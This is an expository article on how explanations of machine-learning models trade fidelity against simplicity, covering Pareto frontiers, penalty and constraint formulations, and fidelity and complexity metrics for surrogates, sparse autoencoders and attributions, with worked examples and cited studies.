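# Fidelity–simplicity frontiers and measures of explanation complexity

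## Why an explanation is a point on a curve

An explanation of an AI model is a simpler object meant to describe what the model does. Most current models are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of numerical parameters set automatically during training, and nobody can read them like a formula. The simpler object may be a list of if–then rules, a short formula, a part of the network itself, or a proof about the network's behaviour. Whoever produces it has to decide how long it should be. A shorter explanation is easier to understand but usually gets more of the model wrong.

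Fidelity, often called "faithfulness" in the literature, is how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. Complexity is the measured size of the explanation, such as the number of rules in a list or the depth of a decision tree. On a graph of fidelity against complexity, each explanation is a point, and the best available points form a curve.

The clearest example is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the outputs of a complex one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the complex model the "teacher" and gives decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models (weighted sums with few terms) as typical surrogates. A researcher runs the teacher on a batch of inputs, then trains the surrogate on the teacher's outputs as if they were the correct answers. The share of new inputs on which the two models agree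 is a measure of fidelity. The survey distinguishes this empirical fidelity, which is measured on a finite sample, from functional equivalence, where surrogate and teacher give the same output on every input in the domain.

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches a model, and the model may itself represent the world poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities and found that a surrogate could track its network closely yet miss the network's predictive gains over simpler models. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. A fidelity score therefore supports conclusions about the network's outputs but few about the subject matter.

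### Why fidelity alone misleads

An exact copy of a network, offered as an explanation, has 100% fidelity because it agrees with the original on every input, but it teaches the recipient nothing new. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, noted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is "the complete description of the model itself". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, went further and argued that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user may not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

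Rudin's claim that an explanation "must be wrong" is a little too strong. A network can be much larger than the function it computes requires, and then a short explanation may match it everywhere (though Rudin would count such a network as interpretable). But the central point still holds. An explanation can always reach perfect fidelity if it is allowed to be large enough, so a fidelity score is meaningful only when reported with the explanation's size.

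Honest methods can have the same problem as the copy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of explaining a network, which is to claim that it carries out a particular algorithm. To test this claim, researchers take part of the internal state that the network reaches on one input, insert it into the network's run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal state into coordinates that can represent the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, there is a map that aligns any given network with any given algorithm.

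Their experiments support this. Language models with random parameters scored 100% on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object, because the map supplied the structure that the network lacked. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the map's complexity could be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one even though the score could not.

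### Domination and the Pareto frontier

One explanation dominates another when it is at least as good on both axes and strictly better on at least one. If error e and complexity c should both be low, x dominates y when e(x) ≤ e(y) and c(x) ≤ c(y), with at least one inequality strict. The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other available explanation dominates. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition with the inequalities reversed, because its correctness and explainability scores should both be high.

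The rest of this section follows an invented example. A bank uses a network to approve or refuse loans, and an analyst has fitted five rule lists to it. The table gives the number of rules in each list and the percentage of applications on which the list disagrees with the network. The last four columns give a combined score, explained below. Lower scores are better, and the best score is in bold.

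| Explanation | Rules | Disagreement (%) | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2.5 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 30.05 | 31 | 32.5 | **34** |
| B | 4 | 24 | 24.2 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 26 | 26.25 | 31 | 38.5 | 46 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | **15** | **30** | 45 |
| E | 20 | 4 | **5** | 24 | 54 | 84 |

B dominates C because it has one rule fewer and disagrees with the network less often, so anyone who cares only about these two quantities has no reason to choose C. The other four are on the frontier. Going from A to B adds three rules and removes six points of disagreement, going from B to D adds six rules and removes nineteen points, and going from D to E adds ten rules and removes one point. Most people would stop at D, but the definition doesn't require it, and an auditor for whom every wrongly described refusal means a lawsuit might well choose E.

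This frontier covers only the five available lists. Another analyst, or a better search procedure, might find a four-rule list with 15% disagreement, and B would then no longer be on the frontier. Proving that no such list exists anywhere in a large class takes a lot of computation, so Joshi and colleagues certify only that no dominating explanation lies within a chosen distance of the given one, measured on the two axes.

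Rudin also argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, but this argument concerns accuracy on the task, not fidelity to another model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-offending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. If the rules are as accurate, the courts could use them instead. But the rules may not describe how COMPAS behaves, because two predictors can be right equally often and still be wrong about different people. Explanations of COMPAS could therefore keep gaining fidelity as they grow well beyond three rules.

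### Penalty or constraint

The frontier narrows the choice and leaves several candidates standing. A common way to get down to one is to add the two costs together:

minimise error + λ × complexity

The number λ (lambda) is the largest increase in error worth accepting to make an explanation one term shorter. Rudin uses this form to train interpretable models directly, with the share of misclassified examples as the error, and interprets λ = 0.01 as a willingness to give up one percentage point of accuracy for a model with one fewer term. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) similarly write the design goal for surrogates as a fidelity term plus λ times a simplicity term. In the table, disagreement is in percentage points, so λ = 1 corresponds to Rudin's 0.01.

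The best-known instance comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) accounts for one output of a model at a time. For an input x, it looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, g ranges over a class of simple models, and π is a weight that is large for inputs close to x and small for distant ones. L is the error of g as an imitation of f, with each input weighted by π, and Ω is the complexity of g, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. No λ appears because Ω can include it. To explain why a classifier put a text in some category, LIME repeatedly deletes random words from the text and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum over the presence or absence of words to the classifier's outputs, minimising the squared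 error and giving the least altered copies the most weight. The result is a short list of words with weights that holds only for texts close to the original.

In the loan example, no value of λ makes the penalty form choose B. B's score is 24 + 4λ and A's is 30 + λ, so B beats A only when λ is below 2. D's score is 5 + 10λ, so B beats D only when λ is above about 3.17. Yet B is on the frontier, and it is the right choice for a loan officer whose form has room for five rules, because D and E do not fit and B disagrees with the network less often than A or C.

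The reason is geometric. For a fixed λ, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and minimising the score means sliding that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a point. The line can only end at points that a string pulled tight underneath them all would touch. Here the string runs directly from A to D. At four rules it passes through 21.7% disagreement, and B, at 24%, sits just above it, so the line cannot end there. Optimisation theorists call such points unsupported. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, states more generally that weighted sums reach only the supported points when the options are discrete or their set is not convex.

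Explanations are usually discrete, since a rule list must have a whole number of rules. How many frontier points a weighted sum misses depends on the problem, but *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that in combinatorial problems the number may grow exponentially with the size of the instance. The points it can still find also tend to be extreme. When both objectives are minimized and the frontier is concave throughout, weighted sums return only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. The loan example has a mild case of this. An analyst who wants an explanation shorter than D and raises λ will see no change until λ passes 2.78, when the answer jumps from ten rules to one.

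A constraint avoids the gap. Instead of pricing complexity, the analyst caps it and minimises the error among whatever fits under the cap:

minimise error subject to complexity ≤ κ

For any κ from 4 to 9, the answer is B. The cap can also go on the other axis, and the shortest list that disagrees with the network on at most 25% of applications is again B. Moving the cap step by step can reach every point on the frontier, supported or not, whereas varying λ does not guarantee this. If a five-rule list with exactly 24% disagreement also existed, a search with a cap of five could return it instead of B, even though B dominates it. The usual remedy, which Ceyhan describes, is to break ties by adding a very small penalty on the capped quantity.

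LIME's complexity penalty, Ω, works as a constraint. In their experiments on text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, so no gain in fidelity can justify going over K. They treat images the same way, with patches of similar pixels in place of words, and use K = 10 in one example. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated it by picking K features with a standard regression technique and then fitting the weights. The resulting explanation stays within the limit but may not be the best one that does.

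*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) includes a complexity cap in its definition of an explanation. A simple model explains a network on some region of inputs if its complexity is at most κ and its error is within a set tolerance of the lowest error that any model in the class achieves. Sometimes no model meets both conditions. In the loan example the lowest error is E's 4%, so with κ = 5 even B qualifies only if the tolerance is at least 20 points. The definition may seem too strict, but it may also seem honest, because a five-rule account of this network is poor and the analyst has to state how poor when setting the tolerance.

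The penalty form suits someone who would accept 2.5 points of disagreement to remove one rule, at every length. For that person, D is the best choice and B is worse than A. But few people would make the same trade at every length. The loan officer doesn't mind adding rules up to the fifth, but won't accept a sixth however much it reduces disagreement. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, prefer to show users the whole frontier for this reason, since any measure of explainability only approximates what a user wants.

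### Bits and entropy

There is no natural way to convert a number of rules into percentage points of fidelity, so λ has to be chosen separately. One proposal is to use description length, which measures both infidelity and complexity in bits. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus its complexity. This is still a weighted sum, with the weight on complexity fixed at one.

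An event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, a one-in-eight event carries three, and a certain event carries none. The entropy of an uncertain outcome is the probability-weighted average of this quantity, or the sum of p × log2(1/p) over the possibilities. It is also the smallest average number of bits per outcome needed to record a long series of independent outcomes. Explanation D disagrees with the bank's network on 5% of applications. Each disagreement carries log2(20), or about 4.32 bits, and each agreement carries about 0.07, so the entropy is about 0.29 bits per application. For B, with 24% disagreement, it is about 0.80. If the disagreements fall at random, recording where each list disagrees with the network over a thousand applications takes roughly 290 bits for D and 800 for B.

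## Choosing a measure of fidelity

To measure fidelity, an analyst must choose what to compare, what distance to use, which inputs to average over, and what baseline counts as zero. These choices can change which explanation scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks existing criteria down into a set of comparisons, a way to assess each comparison, and a way to combine the assessments. The criteria rank explanations differently.

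### Comparing outputs

The simplest measure is output agreement, which the loan example used. It works badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a second bank's network approves 95% of applications. A list with no rules, which approves everybody, agrees with that network 95% of the time but gets every refusal wrong. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for building surrogates from one-question decision trees, notes that overall agreement can also be inadequate when some mistakes are more serious than others. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists computing fidelity separately for each class as an option for imbalanced data. Here, that means computing it once for approvals and once for refusals.

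Agreement also ignores confidence. If the model and the explanation both output probabilities, their difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × log2(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the model's probability and q the explanation's. It is zero only when the two match exactly. If the model gives approval a probability of 60% and the explanation gives it 90%, they agree on the answer, but the divergence is about 0.45 bits. If the model gives it 51% and the explanation 49%, they disagree, but the divergence is about 0.001 bits. A bank that acts only on the yes or no will care more about agreement, and one that sets interest rates from the probability will care more about the divergence.

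For models that output a number, a common choice is the share of the output's variance that the explanation reproduces. Eshbaugh uses it to define a linearity score for a network f:

linearity score = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here g is the linear model that best imitates f, and E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means g imitates f perfectly, and a score of 0 means g does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

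Eshbaugh presented this work, "Faithful to What?", at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. The first of its three datasets is a sanity check, generated from the curve y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network learned the curve almost perfectly, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a function that no straight line fits. The second dataset records medical insurance costs. The linearity score there was 0.92, so the surrogate closely matched the network. But the surrogate explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear regression fitted directly to the data.

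This result was partly inevitable, because linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the data it is fitted to, and no linear surrogate can do better on that data. The informative part is the size of the gap, which was eleven points even at a fidelity that most people would call high. The network's lead over the regression was only nine points, and the surrogate left 8% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained, which is roughly enough to account for the whole lead. Someone who wants to know why the network beats a simpler model needs an explanation of that 8%.

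*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation of a model can still mislead a scientist about the phenomenon being modeled, because the model may predict the phenomenon well without working the way it does.

### Comparing activations

Many explanations concern a network's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite these activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The usual check on the rewriting is variance explained, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as

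variance explained = 1 − mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − μ‖²

where x is an activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and μ is the average activation. This is the same formula as the linearity score, applied to vectors inside the network.

The score gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in some networks one direction accounts for nearly everything. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few enormous activation values. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

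total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Because that remaining variance is only about 0.1% of the total, the SAEs still scored 99.96%. Computing the score again without the dominant direction gives about 67%, which shows how much the SAEs missed.

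Outliers can also lower the score. The SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reconstructed very large activations poorly, so the paper excludes every token (a word or part of a word) whose squared norm exceeded 20 times the median. This removed under 1% of tokens and changed the score by less than 0.03 in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3-8B, the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error. The paper also measures variance from zero, while some others use the same name for a score that measures it from the mean. Measuring from zero can raise a score but never lower it.

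Even a careful variance score measures only the size of the errors, and a small error can matter a great deal if later layers amplify it. *FACE* (2025), a method for breaking a classifier's activations into concepts, therefore adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstruction. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence on an input is at most 0.02 nats, no outcome's probability can shift by more than ten percentage points. Reconstruction error alone gives no such limit. For a similar reason, *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, uses the increase in the model's loss as its primary metric and variance explained as a secondary one.

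### Loss recovered and its baseline

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss is better. To test an SAE, researchers run the model, swap the activations at one point for the SAE's reconstruction, and let the later layers carry on from there. A raw increase in loss is hard to judge, so many papers rescale it:

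loss recovered = 1 − (L_explained − L_model) / (L_ablated − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the original model, L_explained is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_ablated is the loss after ablation, which usually means setting the activations to zero. With zero ablation, an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used SAE benchmark, also uses zero ablation.

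Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with the SAE's reconstruction in place. If the ablated loss is 12, the score is 1 − 0.3/9, or 0.967. If the ablated loss is 5, the score is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85. The SAE does the same damage in both cases, but the first score looks excellent and the second mediocre. The baseline matters even more for bad explanations. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 4.5 scores 0.83 when the ablated loss is 12 and 0.25 when it is 5.

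A baseline of 12 is also suspiciously high. Guessing uniformly over 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of ln(50,000), about 10.8, so zeroing the activations does worse than uniform guessing here. Li and Janson (2024) explain how this can happen in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Ablation deletes information about the input, as intended, but the replacement value can also mislead the later layers, either by resembling activations from another input or by being unlike any that occurred in training.

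Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a small language model, using sentences that should be completed with the indirect object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average value. Most of the damage from zeroing a component therefore came from giving the rest of the network a misleading input. If the 11.1% carried over to the hypothetical model, the ablated loss would fall from 12 to about 4.0 and the SAE's score from 0.967 to 0.70.

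*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports an example of the problem in GPT-4. An SAE with 16 million latents (dictionary items), trained on the model's activations, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this second figure, which is much easier to interpret. Calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in comparable models, which few people outside the large laboratories know.

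Changing the baseline doesn't change which explanations are on the frontier, provided they all share the same one. Loss recovered falls linearly as L_explained rises, so a different baseline only stretches or compresses the curve. Comparisons can mislead when a graph mixes baselines, for instance by including SAEs from different layers or models. Zeroing a single sublayer's output might raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.4, and then an SAE that raises it to 3.3 scores 0.25. Normalised scores for circuits have the same weakness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that one circuit scored systematically lower when the researchers replaced ablated activations with values from other inputs than when they used averages.

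Loss recovered has another defect that no baseline can fix. It compares the model and the explanation only by the probabilities they give the correct tokens. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 40% on each of two texts, and with the reconstruction in place the probabilities are 20% and 80%. The average loss is the same, so the score is 100%, although the predictions differ on both texts. The score can even exceed 100% when the reconstruction lowers the loss, as *C²R* (2026) notes. The KL divergence is therefore worth reporting too, as C²R and Gao and colleagues do.

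### Choosing the inputs

All of these measures are averages over some set of inputs, and the choice of set can matter as much as the formula. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a language model with a more interpretable network and found that the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. Including those cases would probably have raised the figure.

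A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, cutting them from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On strings with bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Another simplification, which made the model draw on exactly one earlier token at a time, slightly outperformed the original on strings with deeper nesting. Relying on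 the first simplification would therefore have meant underestimating the original model, and relying on the second would have meant overestimating it.

Eshbaugh's third dataset, on California house prices, shows a similar instability. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the tails.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
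|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors in predicting the actual prices. Fidelity fell sharply in the lowest tenth. In the highest tenth it was about the same as in the middle, but the surrogate predicted better than the network there, after predicting much worse in the middle, because the network itself was unreliable in the highest tenth.

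If an explanation applies to only some inputs, as a single rule may, the analyst should also report its coverage, the share of inputs it applies to. Average fidelity also doesn't show how unfaithful an explanation can be in the worst case, and bounding that generally requires a proof.

### Matching behaviour or matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful when it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it specifies at each layer closely match the model's own, over a stated distribution of inputs. An explanation can have the first property without the second, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods. Output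 agreement, KL divergence between outputs and loss recovered all measure behavioural faithfulness. The distinction matters in practice, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research teams published seemingly valid explanations of the same model with inconsistent mechanisms.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of an explanation that matches a model's outputs but not its computation. The original model takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Olah trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a layer's input and predicts its output, to imitate this model. When about 5% of the training inputs were copies of one particular list, the transcoder developed a latent that recognised that list and produced a stored answer. The output was right, but the original model does not use stored answers. The pressure towards simplicity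 caused the error, because one memorised latent is sparser than the three needed to compute the absolute values. Penalising differences in how the two networks respond to small changes in the input largely removed the memorised latent. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in another toy model, where transcoders that can write to several later layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

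Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders of this second type and add a correction for each prompt so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Behavioural fidelity on that prompt is therefore guaranteed and is no evidence about the mechanism. To test the mechanism, they disturb the same internal quantity in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

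Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction but doubt that layers are the right units to match, since networks can spread one operation over several layers or combine several operations in one. They instead require an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers to within a tolerance ε, under a distance and a set of inputs that the user chooses. They argue that such an explanation also reproduces the behaviour of the whole, because the parts compose. This is true when ε is zero, but with any larger tolerance small errors in the parts can build up, as they did in Ameisen and colleagues' experiment, so the analyst still has to measure fidelity for the whole.

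## Choosing a measure of complexity

The unit used to count complexity can change the frontier. In the loan example, list B, with four rules, dominated list C, with five. Suppose each of B's rules has six conditions ("income above 40,000 and no missed payments and ...") and each of C's has two. Then B has 24 conditions and C has 10, so B no longer dominates C if we count conditions instead of rules.

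### Counting parts

For rule lists, DFKI's catalogue gives the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule as the usual measures. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) multiplies the two to get the total number of conditions, and uses this total to compare learning methods over ten datasets. Its own method averaged 10.4 rules of 2.28 conditions, or about 24 conditions in all, while two older tree-learning methods, CART and C4.5, averaged about 229 and 1,069. The total doesn't distinguish twelve rules of two conditions from two rules of twelve. It also overstates the complexity of trees. A full tree of depth three has seven tests, but as a rule list it has eight rules of three conditions, or 24 in total, because the top test is repeated in every rule.

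People who read a decision tree in tree form usually measure its complexity by its depth or its number of leaves. Depth is the largest number of questions needed to reach an answer for any one input, and leaves are the endpoints that hold the answers. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats depth as a limit on local complexity, the size of the explanation for a single decision, and associates many leaves with a more complex model overall. An applicant asking about one refusal cares about depth, while an auditor who has to read the whole tree cares about the number of leaves. A tree of yes–no questions with a depth of ten can have as few as 11 leaves or as many as 1,024. Depth also describes only the longest path, so it stays at ten even if 95% of applications get an answer after two questions.

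Counting nodes instead of leaves produces the same frontier. A tree of yes–no questions with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so the two counts always rank trees in the same order. Only the value of λ in a penalty would need adjusting.

For weighted sums, the standard measure is the number of non-zero weights, which LIME caps at K and which is called L0 in its sparse autoencoder counterpart. This count doesn't reflect how complicated each feature's effect is. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and those curves can be simple or highly irregular. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes a common version in which each curve is a staircase and training penalises the number of steps. It also notes that such a model with p features can be converted into a tree of depth at most p, if nodes can have many branches. With five features and ten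 levels per staircase, the model has 50 levels to read, while the equivalent tree has depth five and up to 100,000 leaves. The model is therefore small for someone who only looks up five numbers and adds them, but not for someone who has to check every combination.

Researchers measure the complexity of a formula by counting its terms or operations. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) builds equations for the daily number of asthma visits from a library of candidate functions. A threshold controls how many terms are dropped, and lowering it gave longer equations that fit better. Each term counts once, however complicated it is, so adding a complicated function to the library can shorten the equations without making them easier to understand.

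### The count depends on the language

Parity is an extreme example of this dependence. Ten true–false inputs have odd parity when an odd number of them are true. A decision tree for parity has to test all ten inputs on every path, because changing an untested input would change the right answer. It therefore needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves. A formula that can use XOR ("exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true) needs only nine XORs in a chain.

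| Language | Size of an exact explanation of ten-input parity |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, by depth | 10 questions |
| Decision tree, by leaves | 1,024 leaves |
| Rule set ("odd if any rule holds") | 512 rules of 10 conditions |
| Formula with AND, OR and NOT | 111 operations (NOT is free) |
| The same, with names for intermediate results | 27 operations (NOT is free) |
| Formula with XOR | 9 operations |
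| Language that can count | 1 condition: "the number of yeses is odd" |

The rule set needs one rule for each of the 512 odd combinations, since a rule with fewer than ten conditions would also cover an even one. Without an XOR operator, a formula has to write each XOR as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which repeats both a and b, and the repetitions multiply. If the writer can name and reuse intermediate results, each XOR takes three operations and the total falls to 27.

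Every explanation in the table has perfect fidelity, so a graph that put them all on one complexity axis would mostly compare languages. The same problem occurs with more ordinary functions. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), which concerns policies for choosing whom to treat, proves that a policy with ℓ conditions always fits in a tree of depth ℓ. The converse is false, because a tree of depth two can contain three different conditions. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives an example in which two rules of three conditions each need a tree of depth four. A tree of that depth can also represent eight rules of four conditions each, so an analyst who caps depth at four to allow the two short rules also allows a set of rules several times larger.

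Comparing languages requires a common unit, which is always partly a convention. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares simple substitutes for random forests, which are models that combine the answers of many trees. To put the substitutes on one scale, it identifies decisions by the splitting variables in a tree's nodes, the conditions in a rule and the coefficients of a linear model. This is reasonable, but nothing shows that a coefficient takes a reader as much effort as a yes–no question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object more generally that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a count treats intricate and trivial entities alike. They list two alternatives, description length and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation), and warn that different kinds of simplicity may rank explanations differently. DFKI's catalogue includes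 a cruder measure, file size in bytes, which works for any explanation but also depends on the file format.

### Entropy of attributions

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. Counting features works badly here because most methods give nearly every feature some non-zero score. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed entropy instead. They take the absolute value of each score φᵢ and divide by the total, which gives shares that add up to one:

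pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

The complexity is the entropy of these shares. The paper uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits. If a model has four features with shares (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), each contributes 0.25 × 2 bits and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four features. If the shares are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the large share contributes about 0.04 bits and each small one about 0.07, for a total of about 0.24. A feature count gives four in both cases. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is 4 for the first attribution and about 1.2 for the second.

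Entropy ignores the sign of a score, and a long tail that nobody would read can make it high. If one feature has a share of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is about 5.5 bits, the same as for 45 equally important features, although many readers would say that one feature matters and the rest are noise. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties researchers want from explanations, calls entropy convenient to compute but questions whether it always matches how people think of complexity. Entropy also does not measure how the features combine, so an attribution for ten-input parity can never exceed about 3.3 bits, however large the tree.

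*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, reports entropy and two other measures. The first is the fraction of features whose share exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 gives 100% for the even attribution above and 25% for the uneven one, but a threshold of 0.005 gives 100% for both. The second is effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* credits this measure to Nguyen and Martínez.

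Effective complexity leaves out the long tail of features that hardly affect the model, but it no longer measures only size. An attribution that ranks the features wrongly will need more of them to keep the loss down, so it will look more complex. Plotting effective complexity against fidelity therefore counts the same mistake on both axes.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that combining simple explanations can produce a complex one. Suppose one method gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). Each explanation has zero entropy, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two features. Averaging is still useful because the averaged explanation is never further from the ideal attribution than the individual explanations are on average. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose algorithms that move towards the average only while the entropy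 keeps falling.

### Graininess in heat maps

For an image classifier, an attribution is a heat map with a score for every pixel. Neither a count nor entropy depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling them would turn a clear outline into speckle without changing either number.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure the speckle directly. They study heat maps based on the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes as each pixel changes. A Fourier transform splits a heat map into patterns of different spatial frequencies, from broad patches (low) to pixel-by-pixel flicker (high). If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, then

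expected frequency = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

A lower value means a smoother map. Plain gradient maps tend to be grainy, and many methods smooth them. But Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the grain is partly real. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network's slope changes abruptly. They prove, under assumptions suited to images, that sharp changes in the network's function show up as high frequencies in its gradient map. Smoothing the map then amounts to explaining a smoother surrogate. They call the resulting loss of fidelity the explanation gap, and define it for a model f and surrogate f̃ as

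gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where ∇ is the gradient and x ranges over the training data. Most smoothing methods never construct f̃ explicitly, so in practice the researchers use a proxy, the absolute difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the smoothed one. The table gives some of their results for a small image network, first with standard ReLU units and then retrained with smoother units. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

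| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, smoother units | Gap, smoother units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (averages over noisy copies of the image) | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM (uses only part of the network) | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients (averages along a path of images) | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

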